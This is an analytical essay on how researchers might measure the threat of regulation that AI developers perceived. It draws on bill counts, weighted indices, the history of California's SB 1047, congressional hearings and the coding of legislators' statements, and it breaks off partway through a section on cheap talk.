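# Measuring the regulatory threat that AI developers perceived

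## What a perceived threat of regulation is and why it has to be inferred

Perceived regulatory threat is a firm's estimate, at a given date, of how likely binding rules are and what they would cost it. Economists have used the idea since about 1990 to explain why companies sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. Oil companies, credit card issuers and chemical manufacturers in the United States have all cut prices or pollution when legislators were considering forcing them to.

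The same explanation could apply to artificial intelligence. From 2023 on, the leading developers adopted safeguards such as tests before release and tighter security. They also published safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, points out that the companies judge for themselves whether they have met their own standards. No law required the first frameworks when the companies wrote them, but the expectation of a future law might explain why they did.

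Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework in June, while a state legislature is debating a bill that would require one. The bill may have prompted the framework, or the company may have been drafting it for a year and would have published it anyway, because large customers asked for it or its researchers thought the risks were real. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need to know how likely the bill seemed to pass, and how expensive it looked, to the people who approved the framework in the weeks when they approved it, and that information isn't in the public record.

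### Three different probabilities

A law's chance of passing can mean three things: the real chance, which is the odds a well-informed, disinterested observer would give; the chance the firm perceives, which may be higher or lower; and the chance the firm professes to legislators, investors, journalists or its own staff. Only the perceived chance can have influenced the firm's decisions, and outsiders cannot observe it directly.

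The actual chance of regulation and the chance a firm perceives differ mainly because firms and outsiders have different information. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) sorts official pressure on companies along two axes, from private to public and from informal to formal. Researchers can observe public, formal pressure, such as a hearing or a draft bill, but outsiders rarely learn of private, informal pressure, such as a senator's worried phone call to a chief executive. A developer could therefore have felt considerable pressure in a month when the public record shows none. The paper also argues that formal steps toward regulation suggest more commitment than talk does, which makes it somewhat less of a problem when researchers have only the formal steps to work with. A firm may also have perceived less of a threat than the public record suggests. For example, a small company with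 no lobbyist in Sacramento may have missed a bill that every policy analyst was following.

Even a public remark can be read in more than one way. Opening a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal told the AI industry that it "doesn't have to wait for Congress", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A company could take that as encouragement, or as a warning about what would happen if it waited.

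A firm's public statements are even less direct evidence of the threat it perceives. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) reported that day. His statement doesn't show how likely he thought regulation was. An executive could call for regulation without risk if he was sure Congress would do nothing, and would have good reason to do so if he was sure it would act and wanted to influence the rules. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), an interview study, found companies hoping that a show of responsibility would earn them a say in regulation.

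Statements made inside a company are not much more reliable as evidence of the threat it perceived. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, reports that practitioners frequently invoke regulatory risk to win support from colleagues. A leaked memo about a coming law might therefore record what the company expected or what a safety team thought would persuade the finance department.

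A bill's cost to developers has to be estimated as carefully as its probability of passing, because bills change on their way through the legislature. SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, at first had no requirement for outside evaluation. Legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. A developer could therefore have revised its view of the threat twice that summer without changing its estimate of the bill's chances.

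### Forestalling

Forestalling means adopting a safeguard to make regulation less likely or milder. In the simplest case the safeguard affects only the likelihood. Write p₀ for the probability of regulation that the firm sees if it does nothing, p₁ for the probability if it adopts the safeguard, and L for its loss if regulation comes. C is the safeguard's cost, net of any other benefit it brings, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar at the time when the loss would fall. The firm forestalls if

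δ × (p₀ − p₁) × L > C

In an invented example, regulation would cost a developer $1 billion, and publishing a safety framework would cut the probability of regulation from 30% to 25%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the framework is worth 0.9 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $45 million. The developer publishes it if the work costs $20 million but not if it costs $60 million. If the developer thinks the framework would lower the probability by only one percentage point, the value drops to $9 million and it doesn't publish in either case. Everything on the left side of the inequality is the firm's belief. A developer that overestimates its influence over legislators will try to forestall regulation when it has no need to, and that still counts as a response to perceived threat.

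The theory goes back to Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*. Their firm is a monopolist that can keep legislators away by charging less than the monopoly price. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, restates the mechanism. Each of N legislators can propose a bill at a personal cost K, in time and effort. If anyone does, regulation follows and every legislator enjoys a benefit B, which depends on how much better off society is under regulation than under the firm's present conduct. Each would rather that a colleague did the work. In equilibrium every legislator proposes with just the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, and the chance that at least one bill appears is

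1 − (K/B)^(N/(N−1))

When the firm restrains itself, it leaves less for regulation to fix, which lowers the benefit of regulation, B. With two legislators, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the chance of regulation is 75%. If restraint lowers the benefit to 1.25, the chance falls to 36%. Glazer and McMillan showed that a firm facing this threat always charges less than it would without it.

This model treats a proposed bill as equivalent to a law. But a developer in 2024 had to guess both whether legislators would pass a bill and whether the governor would sign it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, and the governor vetoed it.

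The model also assumes a single firm, but AI has several, and if one publishes a framework that calms legislators, its rivals benefit without contributing. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced the demand for stricter rules among voters, activists and government officials, and did so most when every company in the industry joined. A developer acting alone may therefore reduce the probability of regulation only slightly, and a joint pledge may reduce it more. American drug makers seem to have reached the same conclusion in 1993, when many of them settled on the same percentage price rise while Washington debated price controls (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006, *Coordinating on Lower Prices*).

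In July 2023, seven AI developers made a joint pledge of this kind, which Biden (2023) announced in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*. But the White House fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also announced an executive order and plans for legislation. If the companies signed in the hope of limiting regulation, milder rules were probably a more realistic aim than no rules.

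A safeguard can be worth paying for even if it only makes the rules milder. Suppose the safeguard in the example does not change the 30% probability but softens the bill, reducing the developer's loss from $1 billion to $800 million. It is then worth 0.9 × 0.30 × $200 million, or $54 million, which is more than it was worth when it lowered the probability. CSIS finds that the most burdensome American state proposals failed while bills close to existing industry practice became law. This is consistent with developers adopting safeguards to get milder rules, but equally consistent with legislators copying what companies had already shown to be workable.

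A greater threat of regulation does not always lead firms to do more to forestall it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models polluting firms facing consumers who must pay to organise before they can press for regulation. If organising is very expensive, the firms face no real threat and do not cut pollution. Over a middle range of costs, they cut pollution just enough that consumers prefer not to organise. If organising is very cheap, preventing it would take such deep cuts that the firms may accept regulation instead. A researcher who tests only for a linear relationship between threat and safeguards could therefore find none, even if firms were responding to the threat throughout.

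### Complying early

Anticipatory compliance means adopting a safeguard early because the firm expects a rule that will require it. The firm takes the odds of the rule as given and decides whether to build now or later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a testing programme costs $30 million to build now and $40 million to build in a rush after a law passes. With the same discount factor of 0.9, waiting has an expected cost of 0.9 × p × $40 million, where p is the probability of the law. If p is 30%, waiting has an expected cost of $10.8 million, so the firm waits. If p is 90%, the expected cost is $32.4 million, so the firm builds now. Building now becomes less expensive than waiting when p is above about 83%.

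A firm's reason to comply early depends on how likely it thinks regulation is, while its reason to forestall regulation depends on how much it thinks it can reduce that likelihood. If a law looks certain whatever the firm does, the firm has the strongest reason to comply early and no reason to try to forestall the law, though it may still want to soften it. If a bill's passage depends on a few votes, the firm tends to have more reason to try to forestall it and less reason to comply early.

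There is decent evidence from outside AI that firms act on rules that do not yet exist. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) tracked nearly 43,000 proposals by American federal agencies since 1995, about a third of which never became final. Companies with more relevant proposals pending had higher overhead costs and lower profits, and the association was stronger where the proposals were more likely to become final. We would expect this pattern if firms respond to how probable a rule is, although the extra overhead might have gone to lawyers as easily as to new safeguards. Early compliance also carries a risk not included in the arithmetic above. One participant in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* observed that whatever a company builds now may conflict with the final rule.

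Firms can oppose a rule and prepare for it at the same time. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, found that banks lobbied against Basel III, a set of international banking rules, while changing their business models to reduce how much they would lose if it came in. A negotiated pledge also blurs the distinction. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter bargaining under the threat of legislation. The amount of clean-up they agree on depends on how likely the legislation is. If signing removes the threat, the probability after signing, p₁, is zero, so the change in probability equals its original level.

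Some firms may want the rule. Saglam describes a model by Denicolò in which a company that can meet strict standards more cheaply than its competitor does more than the law requires, to persuade the regulator that strict standards are affordable. For that company, L is negative. An AI developer that already spends heavily on safety could be in this position, and its safeguards would cluster around pending bills just as those of a developer that feared the rule would.

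### What makes a proxy good

A proxy is something observable that stands in for what nobody can observe directly. It is valid if it tracks the firm's estimate of the threat and not something else. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as their proxy for the threat of pollution rules, and found lower toxic releases in states with proportionally more members. The choice is reasonable because organised residents can press for regulation more easily. But members can also embarrass a company or refuse to buy from it, so a plant manager may clean up for those reasons rather than because of the threat of regulation.

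A rise in the proxy should mean a rise in the threat, but a company may lobby more because it fears a bill or because it wants one. The threat should also influence the safeguard, not the reverse. People may join conservation groups because local factories are dirty, in which case pollution is driving the proxy. Maxwell and colleagues handled this with a two-stage estimate, which first predicts membership from other factors and then uses the prediction in place of the actual figure. With AI, the more likely problem is that a successful safeguard calms legislators. Hearings then become less frequent after the frameworks appear, so the data show many safeguards and little threat in the cases where the safeguards forestalled regulation.

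Dates must be precise enough to put events in order. An annual figure for 2024 cannot show whether a framework from May came before or after the month in which a bill began to look serious. The date of enactment is also a poor starting point, because the average proposal in Chang and colleagues' data was under consideration for 29 months, and companies were already adjusting during that time.

A good proxy also varies by firm. Chang and colleagues matched the topics of pending federal rules with the topics that each company discussed on its conference calls with investors. Economy-wide swings accounted for half of the variation in the resulting measure, industry for another tenth, and firm-level differences for the remaining 40%, which a single national index would have missed. Their method is hard to apply to AI because it covers rules from federal agencies, whereas much of the threat to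 developers came from state bills. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private for most of these years, also held no public investor calls.

Finally, the firm should not be able to set the proxy's value to suit itself. Chang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their measure works even if a company never mentions regulation, and they cite a finding that 70% of firms avoid the subject on quarterly earnings calls. This requirement is hard to combine with validity, because the most direct evidence of a company's expectations is what it says, and it chooses what to say. A company has far less control over a count of bills, but the count does not show whether anyone at the company was worried.

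### The American episodes

The regulatory threat to developers in the United States changed mainly through eight episodes, some of which raised it and others lowered it. National rules began to look much less likely in January 2025, but California enacted its own law that September, so a developer estimating the threat had to account for both. Some of the later episodes concern federal preemption, in which a national law or action overrides state laws. CSIS supplies the dates for most of the state and later federal actions, usually to the month.

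- May 16, 2023: a Senate Judiciary Committee panel questions Altman and two other witnesses about rules for AI.
- July 21, 2023: President Biden announces voluntary commitments by seven AI companies.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- January 2025: the new Trump administration turns against Biden's federal AI safety requirements, a reversal that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* attributes to Executive Order 14179.
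- July 2025: the Senate votes against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which makes developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an order that creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- June 2026: an executive order sets up voluntary government access to models before release, and on June 12 an export-control directive bars non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.

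## Counts of bills, votes and hearings

Half of those eight episodes were hearings, votes, vetoes or signatures, so legislative records are a natural first proxy for the threat that developers perceived. The records are public and give exact dates. The easiest way to use them is to count the AI bills that legislators introduce and pass each year, and the hearings they hold. Several organisations do this, but their totals differ because they define an AI bill differently.

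### Who counts AI bills

Policy papers often take their state figures from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, state legislators introduced 634 AI bills and enacted 99 in 2024, then introduced 1,208 and enacted 144 in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures also keeps a tracker. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that this tracker showed more than 800 bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia by March 20, 2026. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, describes a free tracker of state bills that the University of Denver has since launched.

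Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts only the bills that become law. Its staff search the websites of all 50 state legislatures for laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts fewer than 10 such state laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The rule is consistent, but it can include a state budget with one line for AI research and miss a law on automated hiring tools that never uses the phrase. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) found 43 laws from 2023 to 2025 that set aside money for AI, some of it for forecasting wildfires or controlling invasive species.

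New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 state AI laws in 2025, as its director reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). The centre separately counted 37 laws on data centres, which would bring the total to 196.

| Count of state AI bills or laws | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced, MultiState | 634 | 1,208 | – |
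| Introduced, state legislatures' association, via Free State Foundation | – | over 1,000 | over 800 by March 20 |
| Enacted, MultiState | 99 | 144 | – |
| Enacted, Stanford HAI | 131 | 150 | – |
| Enacted, New York University, via Babwah Brennen | – | 159 | 109 by July 1 |

Sources differ on how fast the number of enacted laws grew, as well as on the number itself. MultiState's figures show a 45% rise from 2024 to 2025. Stanford's show a 15% rise if the 2024 figure is taken from the institute's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, though the method may have changed between editions. The choice of source could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about whether the threat to developers grew quickly in 2025.

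The date of a count also matters, because states work to different calendars. In September 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) noted that California ranked first for active AI bills but only twelfth for bills signed into law. Its governor signs most of them in September and October, and in Stanford's count California finished the year with 20 new AI laws, more than any other state. The July 2026 figure of 109 also predates California's autumn signings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September alone Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators and auditors, 13 on children's safety online, seven on data centres and 13 more on AI.

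Federal counts differ even more. Stanford's report lists 25 AI-related laws that Congress passed between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 country's legislature passed. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only selected topics, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That law requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. The American Action Forum, a think tank, and the Brennan Center, a legal institute, also track federal bills. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* sorts them by intent into five categories, including "Mitigating Harms".

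### Why the number of introduced bills is weak evidence

According to MultiState, only about 16% of the state AI bills introduced in 2024 became law, and about 12% of those introduced in 2025.

Few of the bills would bind developers of advanced models. Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws were citing in Congress the claim that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined that claim in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+" AI state bills that would hobble innovation*. He estimates that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, which would leave about 60 of 1,000 bills. He would be surprised if more than 40 or so a year mattered for frontier development. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also thought that only a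 few dozen were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

Counts of enacted laws also include many that don't regulate AI developers. Hayden cites an earlier MultiState count in which 136 AI bills became law in 2025, only 26 of which directly regulated AI companies. Those 26 include rules for companies that use AI as well as for those that develop it, so the number that regulate developers is smaller. Babwah Brennen reports that California and New York enacted laws in 2025 requiring developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year, but only these two became laws of the kind that might explain why a developer wrote a safety framework.

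Some bills are mainly symbolic, since a senator can introduce a bill to publicise an issue without expecting it to pass. A developer's lobbyists would know this, but a count gives such a bill the same weight as any other. In September 2026 the Senate had three prominent AI proposals, including a "kill switch" bill and a ban on superintelligence. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none had a timetable for a vote.

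Other bills reduce the threat, but a federal preemption bill adds one to the count of AI bills, just as a bill requiring outside audits does. If Congress took up ten preemption bills in a year and no other AI bills, the count would rise by ten even though developers had good reason to feel safer.

### Building a weighted index

A better measure would estimate what the pending bills together could be expected to cost a developer. For each bill it multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

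threat = sum over bills of (direction × chance of passage × cost)

A researcher first has to discard the bills that would not bind developers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the label "AI legislation" is too imprecise to be useful, and sorts policies by whom they target, from chip designers through model developers to end users. The researcher could keep only the bills aimed at model developers, but would have to read the text of the bills to find them. The American Action Forum's "Mitigating Harms" category includes a bill that would ask the Commerce Department to study the security of telephone networks, one that would make employers report layoffs caused by AI, and one that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Only the copyright bill would bind developers, and it wouldn't explain why a company started testing its models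 for dangerous capabilities.

Direction is +1 for a bill that adds duties and −1 for a bill that removes them. Some bills do both. Hayden describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would override some state laws while leaving states free to protect children and consumers more strongly. Scoring each provision of such a bill separately is better than giving the whole bill one score. Blackburn had not introduced the draft as of April 2026, so a count of introduced bills would have missed it, even though developers could read it.

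A bill's chance of passage should depend on the stage it has reached. To estimate that chance, a researcher would take the bills from past sessions that reached each stage and calculate what share became law. Published totals give only the overall rate. Each legislature needs a separate calculation, because the same stage can mean different things. In California, SB 1047 went from its last Senate committee to a vote of the full Senate in five days. In Congress, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

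The researcher should also calculate passage rates only from sessions that had ended by the date in question. Developers in August 2024 didn't know that the governor would veto SB 1047, so the index for that month shouldn't give the bill a low weight because of the veto. Few past bills resemble those that would bind the largest developers. The passage rate for all AI bills is probably too high for these bills, since it includes measures that don't face comparable opposition, such as a budget line for university research. Where a prediction market exists, its odds could replace the historical rates.

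Cost is the hardest quantity to estimate. A rough scale may have to suffice, with disclosure rules at the bottom, yearly outside audits above them, and limits on releasing models near the top. The costs of different bills also overlap. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would require audits and transparency reports, came out of a broader bill called the Great American AI Act. Counting both bills at full cost would count the same audit twice. Similarly, a safety framework written for California would cover much of what New York requires, so the second state's law costs less to comply with than the first.

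In an invented example, legislators across the country have introduced 100 bills that would bind developers. Each has a 1% chance of becoming law and would cost a developer $10 million. Another bill, which would cost a developer $200 million, is awaiting a governor's decision and has a 50% chance of being signed.

- 100 introduced bills: 100 × 0.01 × $10 million = $10 million
- one bill on the governor's desk: 0.50 × $200 million = $100 million

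The bill on the governor's desk outweighs the other hundred by ten to one. That result depends as much on cost as on stage. If every bill cost the same, the hundred introduced bills would weigh more, because they would amount to one expected law and the bill on the desk to half of one. The bill on the desk outweighs the hundred only if it costs more than twice as much as the average introduced bill. If the governor vetoes it, the index falls from $110 million to $10 million, while the number of bills introduced that year stays at 101.

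Multiplying by cost creates a problem when a bill is extremely expensive and extremely unlikely to pass. Suppose a ban on superintelligence would cost a leading developer $500 billion and has a one in a thousand chance of passing. It would add $500 million to the index, nearly five times as much as everything else in the example, and a small error in the probability would change the total greatly. Nobody can estimate a chance that small from a few years of AI bills. It would be sensible to calculate the index both with and without such bills, and to distrust any finding that depends on including them.

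### Preemption and the moratorium vote

Preemption does not fit neatly into a sum, because the amount it saves a developer depends on what the states would otherwise do. It is easier to treat it as a discount on the state bills:

threat from the states = (1 − chance of preemption) × sum of the state bills

A count of state bills would not have changed in the week of the July 2025 vote on the ten-year moratorium, but the threat from those bills could have risen. If a developer in June saw a 40% chance that Congress would pass the moratorium, the $110 million threat from state bills in the example fell to $66 million. When the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, the threat returned to $110 million, a rise of two thirds, even though no state legislator had done anything.

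The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Senators may join the winning side once a proposal has collapsed, so the margin doesn't show that 99 senators wanted AI regulation or that the moratorium never had a chance. The date of the vote is more useful than the margin because it marks when developers could no longer count on that moratorium. Carnegie observed that the defeat returned attention to the states, especially to three bills on frontier models.

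Congress did not pass preemption later that year either, and the executive order of December 2025 could not take the place of a federal law. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) says that only Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws. The order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal broadband money. MultiState reports that this threat helped persuade Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills, although the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the state laws it objected to.

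There is some evidence of a wider effect. Babwah Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell much less, from 121 to 109. He found no simple pattern by party or by broadband funding, although the states with the most funding to lose should have held back most if losing it was what deterred them. The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. States passed more laws on child safety and data centres, which the order had exempted. Only Illinois was about to enact a full safety law for frontier models, with yearly outside audits. Developers of advanced models could therefore have perceived a considerably smaller threat from most states even though the total number of laws fell by only 10%.

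### SB 1047 as a test case

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. In yearly counts it is only one of the 634 bills introduced in 2024, and it is not among that year's laws because the governor vetoed it. Yet for several months it was probably the most serious regulatory threat that American developers had faced.

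The votes below come from two bill-tracking sites, LegiScan's *Votes* for the stages up to July and FastDemocracy for the Assembly vote and the veto. The probabilities are invented, and the last column is based on the assumption that the law would have cost a developer $200 million.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote | Invented chance of becoming law | Weight in the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
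| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 | 20% | $40 million |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 | 30% | $60 million |
| June 18 | First Assembly committee | 8–0 | 35% | $70 million |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | 40% | $80 million |
| Late August | Full Assembly | 48–16 | 50% | $100 million |
| September 29 | Governor's veto | – | 0% | $0 |

A monthly index would rise through the summer and drop at the end of September, changes that a yearly count would not show. A researcher could compare the index with the dates on which companies published safeguards. If developers were trying to forestall the bill, their safeguards should cluster between May and September, when there was still time to influence legislators or the governor.

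Support for the bill weakened as it came closer to becoming law. One senator voted against it in May, while 16 Assembly members voted against it and another 15 did not vote. Legislators risk little by supporting a bill early, because they know it will change and may never return to them. The committee votes of 5–0 and 8–0 would therefore have been a poor guide to how the governor would act. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and the bill had received 48. Assigning the bill a zero chance of becoming law after September 29 is therefore only a slight simplification.

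Legislators also amended the bill repeatedly, including in July and August. The table hides the effect of those changes because it holds the cost constant. If amendments had reduced the cost from $300 million in May to $200 million in August, while the chance of passage rose from 30% to 50%, the weight would have risen only from $90 million to $100 million. A developer might then have felt little more threatened in August than in May, although the bill was much closer to becoming law.

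Even a carefully weighted index of bills misses threats that don't come from bills. In September 2026, Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Lau and colleagues list this among the actions that states and private litigants took while bills were stalled in Congress. The export-control directive against two Anthropic models in June 2026 required no new law.

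### Hearings

Hearings show which subjects legislators are paying attention to, sometimes well before there is a bill. The main published series, from Stanford HAI, counts witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings rather than the hearings themselves. There were 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and coincided with the start of the voluntary commitments.

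A count of witnesses gives each witness equal weight. The May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman accounts for three of that year's 131 witnesses, about 2%, although it was one of the clearest signals that Congress might regulate developers. The count also treats a hearing on how to remove obstacles for AI companies the same as one on how to license them. The total was still 102 in 2025, when federal policy had turned toward deregulation.

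Stanford also classifies witnesses by sector and subject. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%. Legislators may have been questioning the companies they intended to regulate, or asking those companies which rules to avoid. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses testified on general AI governance and 74 on national security and defence. A defence hearing about buying AI for the armed forces poses no obvious threat to developers and may lead to sales.

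To use hearings as a proxy, a researcher would have to code each one by hand, recording its date, whether the committee has the power to write the relevant law, whether a particular bill is under discussion, whether the subject is developers' conduct, and whether the aim is to add or remove rules. A hearing on a particular bill is part of that bill's progress and should not be counted again. Two people should code the same transcripts independently, because the aim of a hearing is often a matter of judgement.

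Federal hearings on AI have probably not been a good predictor of binding rules for developers. The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in 2023, but by the end of September 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring safeguards for frontier models. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned the electricity costs of data centres. General governance had drawn the most witnesses, but the main AI law Congress passed in those years, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, dealt with intimate images. One surge in one legislature is too little evidence to estimate how often hearings lead to laws.

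Developers in May 2023 did not know that little would follow from the congressional hearings on AI, so the hearings may still have raised the threat they perceived. If so, the effect should have faded as months passed without a bill. A company that remembered how few laws came out of Congress's hearings on social media may have discounted the AI hearings from the start. In the states, hearings are more closely tied to legislation because committees there meet to vote on particular bills. Stanford's series covers only Congress, so it omits the committee hearings at which California legislators advanced SB 1047.

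## What legislators and presidents said and did

Hearing transcripts record what legislators wanted and whom they invited. Speeches, press releases and social media posts can also reveal a politician's intentions, sometimes months before anyone drafts a bill. These sources are harder to use than a count of bills because a researcher has to decide what each statement means and how seriously a company would have taken it.

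### Coding statements

Records of what legislators said are plentiful. *Politics of Feelings* (2026), a study of emotional language in Congress, uses the Congressional Record, the official transcript of floor debates, from 1973 to 2024. Removing duplicates, speeches of fewer than ten words and procedural remarks such as motions to adjourn left 1,766,113 speeches. *CoCoHD* (2024) is a dataset of committee hearings. Social media posts need a separate search.

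Each statement about AI then needs a code for its direction (toward more rules or fewer), its specificity, and the speaker's power to act on it. Direction can be hard to judge because a politician can worry about AI without wanting to restrain developers. At a House roundtable described by the Office of Rep. Min, one member asked whether AI-made pornographic images of real people should be illegal. Another feared that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces use lethal force. A rule addressing the second concern might require developers to weaken a safeguard.

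The same politician can make both vague and specific statements about regulation. At a hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and called the scenario "a wake-up call for Congress" (U.S. Congress, 2025). He was talking about China's push for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so a coder could read the remark as a call for regulation or for faster American development. He has also clearly supported regulation, saying that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to be aligned with human values.

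Coding by keyword takes little effort but is crude. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, searched 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019 for words linked to ethics, innovation or international competition. The share of tweets touching on ethics rose from almost none to about half over that period. This rise isn't enough to show growing support for regulation, because the keywords identify only a tweet's topic. A tweet praising a company's ethical principles would count the same as one demanding a law.

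Language models can classify speeches by meaning. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. To find the speeches about AI and work, they used word lists in many languages to pick out 19,411 candidates, then used Google's Gemini model to narrow these to 5,317. The model also labelled each speech by whether it presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and by what response it proposed. Of the proposed responses, 55% were to enable and invest in AI, and 22% were to regulate or restrict it. American speeches leaned strongly toward presenting AI as an opportunity.

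These figures are a poor measure of the threat to developers of advanced models. The regulation category includes taxes on robots and workers' rights over automated management, and the study covers floor debates in lower houses, so it excludes the Senate hearings on AI. The study's design is more useful than its results. For example, the researchers did not tell the model a speaker's party, to keep it from labelling speeches by reputation. This may not be enough, since *CoCoHD* cites a finding that word choice alone can reveal a speaker's party.

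A researcher also has to check that different coders give the same answers. Raw agreement is misleading when most statements fall into one category, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark 10% of speeches as calling for regulation, they would agree on 82% of speeches even if they assigned the labels at random. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If the coders actually agree on 90% of speeches, kappa is only 0.44. Chueri and Törnberg compared the model's judgements of relevance with a person's on 538 speeches and got a kappa of 0.947. It fell to 0.679 on 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, which a second person coded. Statements about a pending bill would probably resemble the difficult speeches, since legislators hedge.

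Some studies classify politicians instead of statements. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a reporter at the Washington news site NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their public remarks and bills. The reporter labeled nearly 70% of Republicans generally positive toward AI and nearly 60% of Democrats generally critical, then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Democratic press officers objected so often that the reporter moved a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". The corrections may have made the labels fairer, but they also let politicians change their own labels. The labels also don't show what these members would vote for, which a developer would want to know when deciding how much to worry about regulation.

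*What Washington Says About AGI* used one language model to research every member of Congress and another to score them, at a cost of about $300. The model found no substantial quotations from 151 members, and the author calls the scores noisy. The scores showed no obvious party split in how seriously members took AGI. This doesn't contradict NOTUS, because a Republican who expects AGI soon may want the United States to build it first, but it shows how much the results depend on the question asked.

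The number of statements about AI is becoming a worse measure of how much legislators care about it. Congressional staff now use chatbots to write speeches and prepare hearing questions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (Decker) ran the Congressional Record through an AI-text detector, which flagged 25% of the documents submitted over a recent three-month period. If statements take less effort to produce, there will be more of them even if nobody cares more about the subject. Counting the members who speak about AI would be safer than counting their speeches.

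### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. A company learns little from cheap talk when it would hear the same words with or without a bill on the way. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after = odds before × (chance of hearing the statement if a bill is coming ÷ chance of hearing it if none is)

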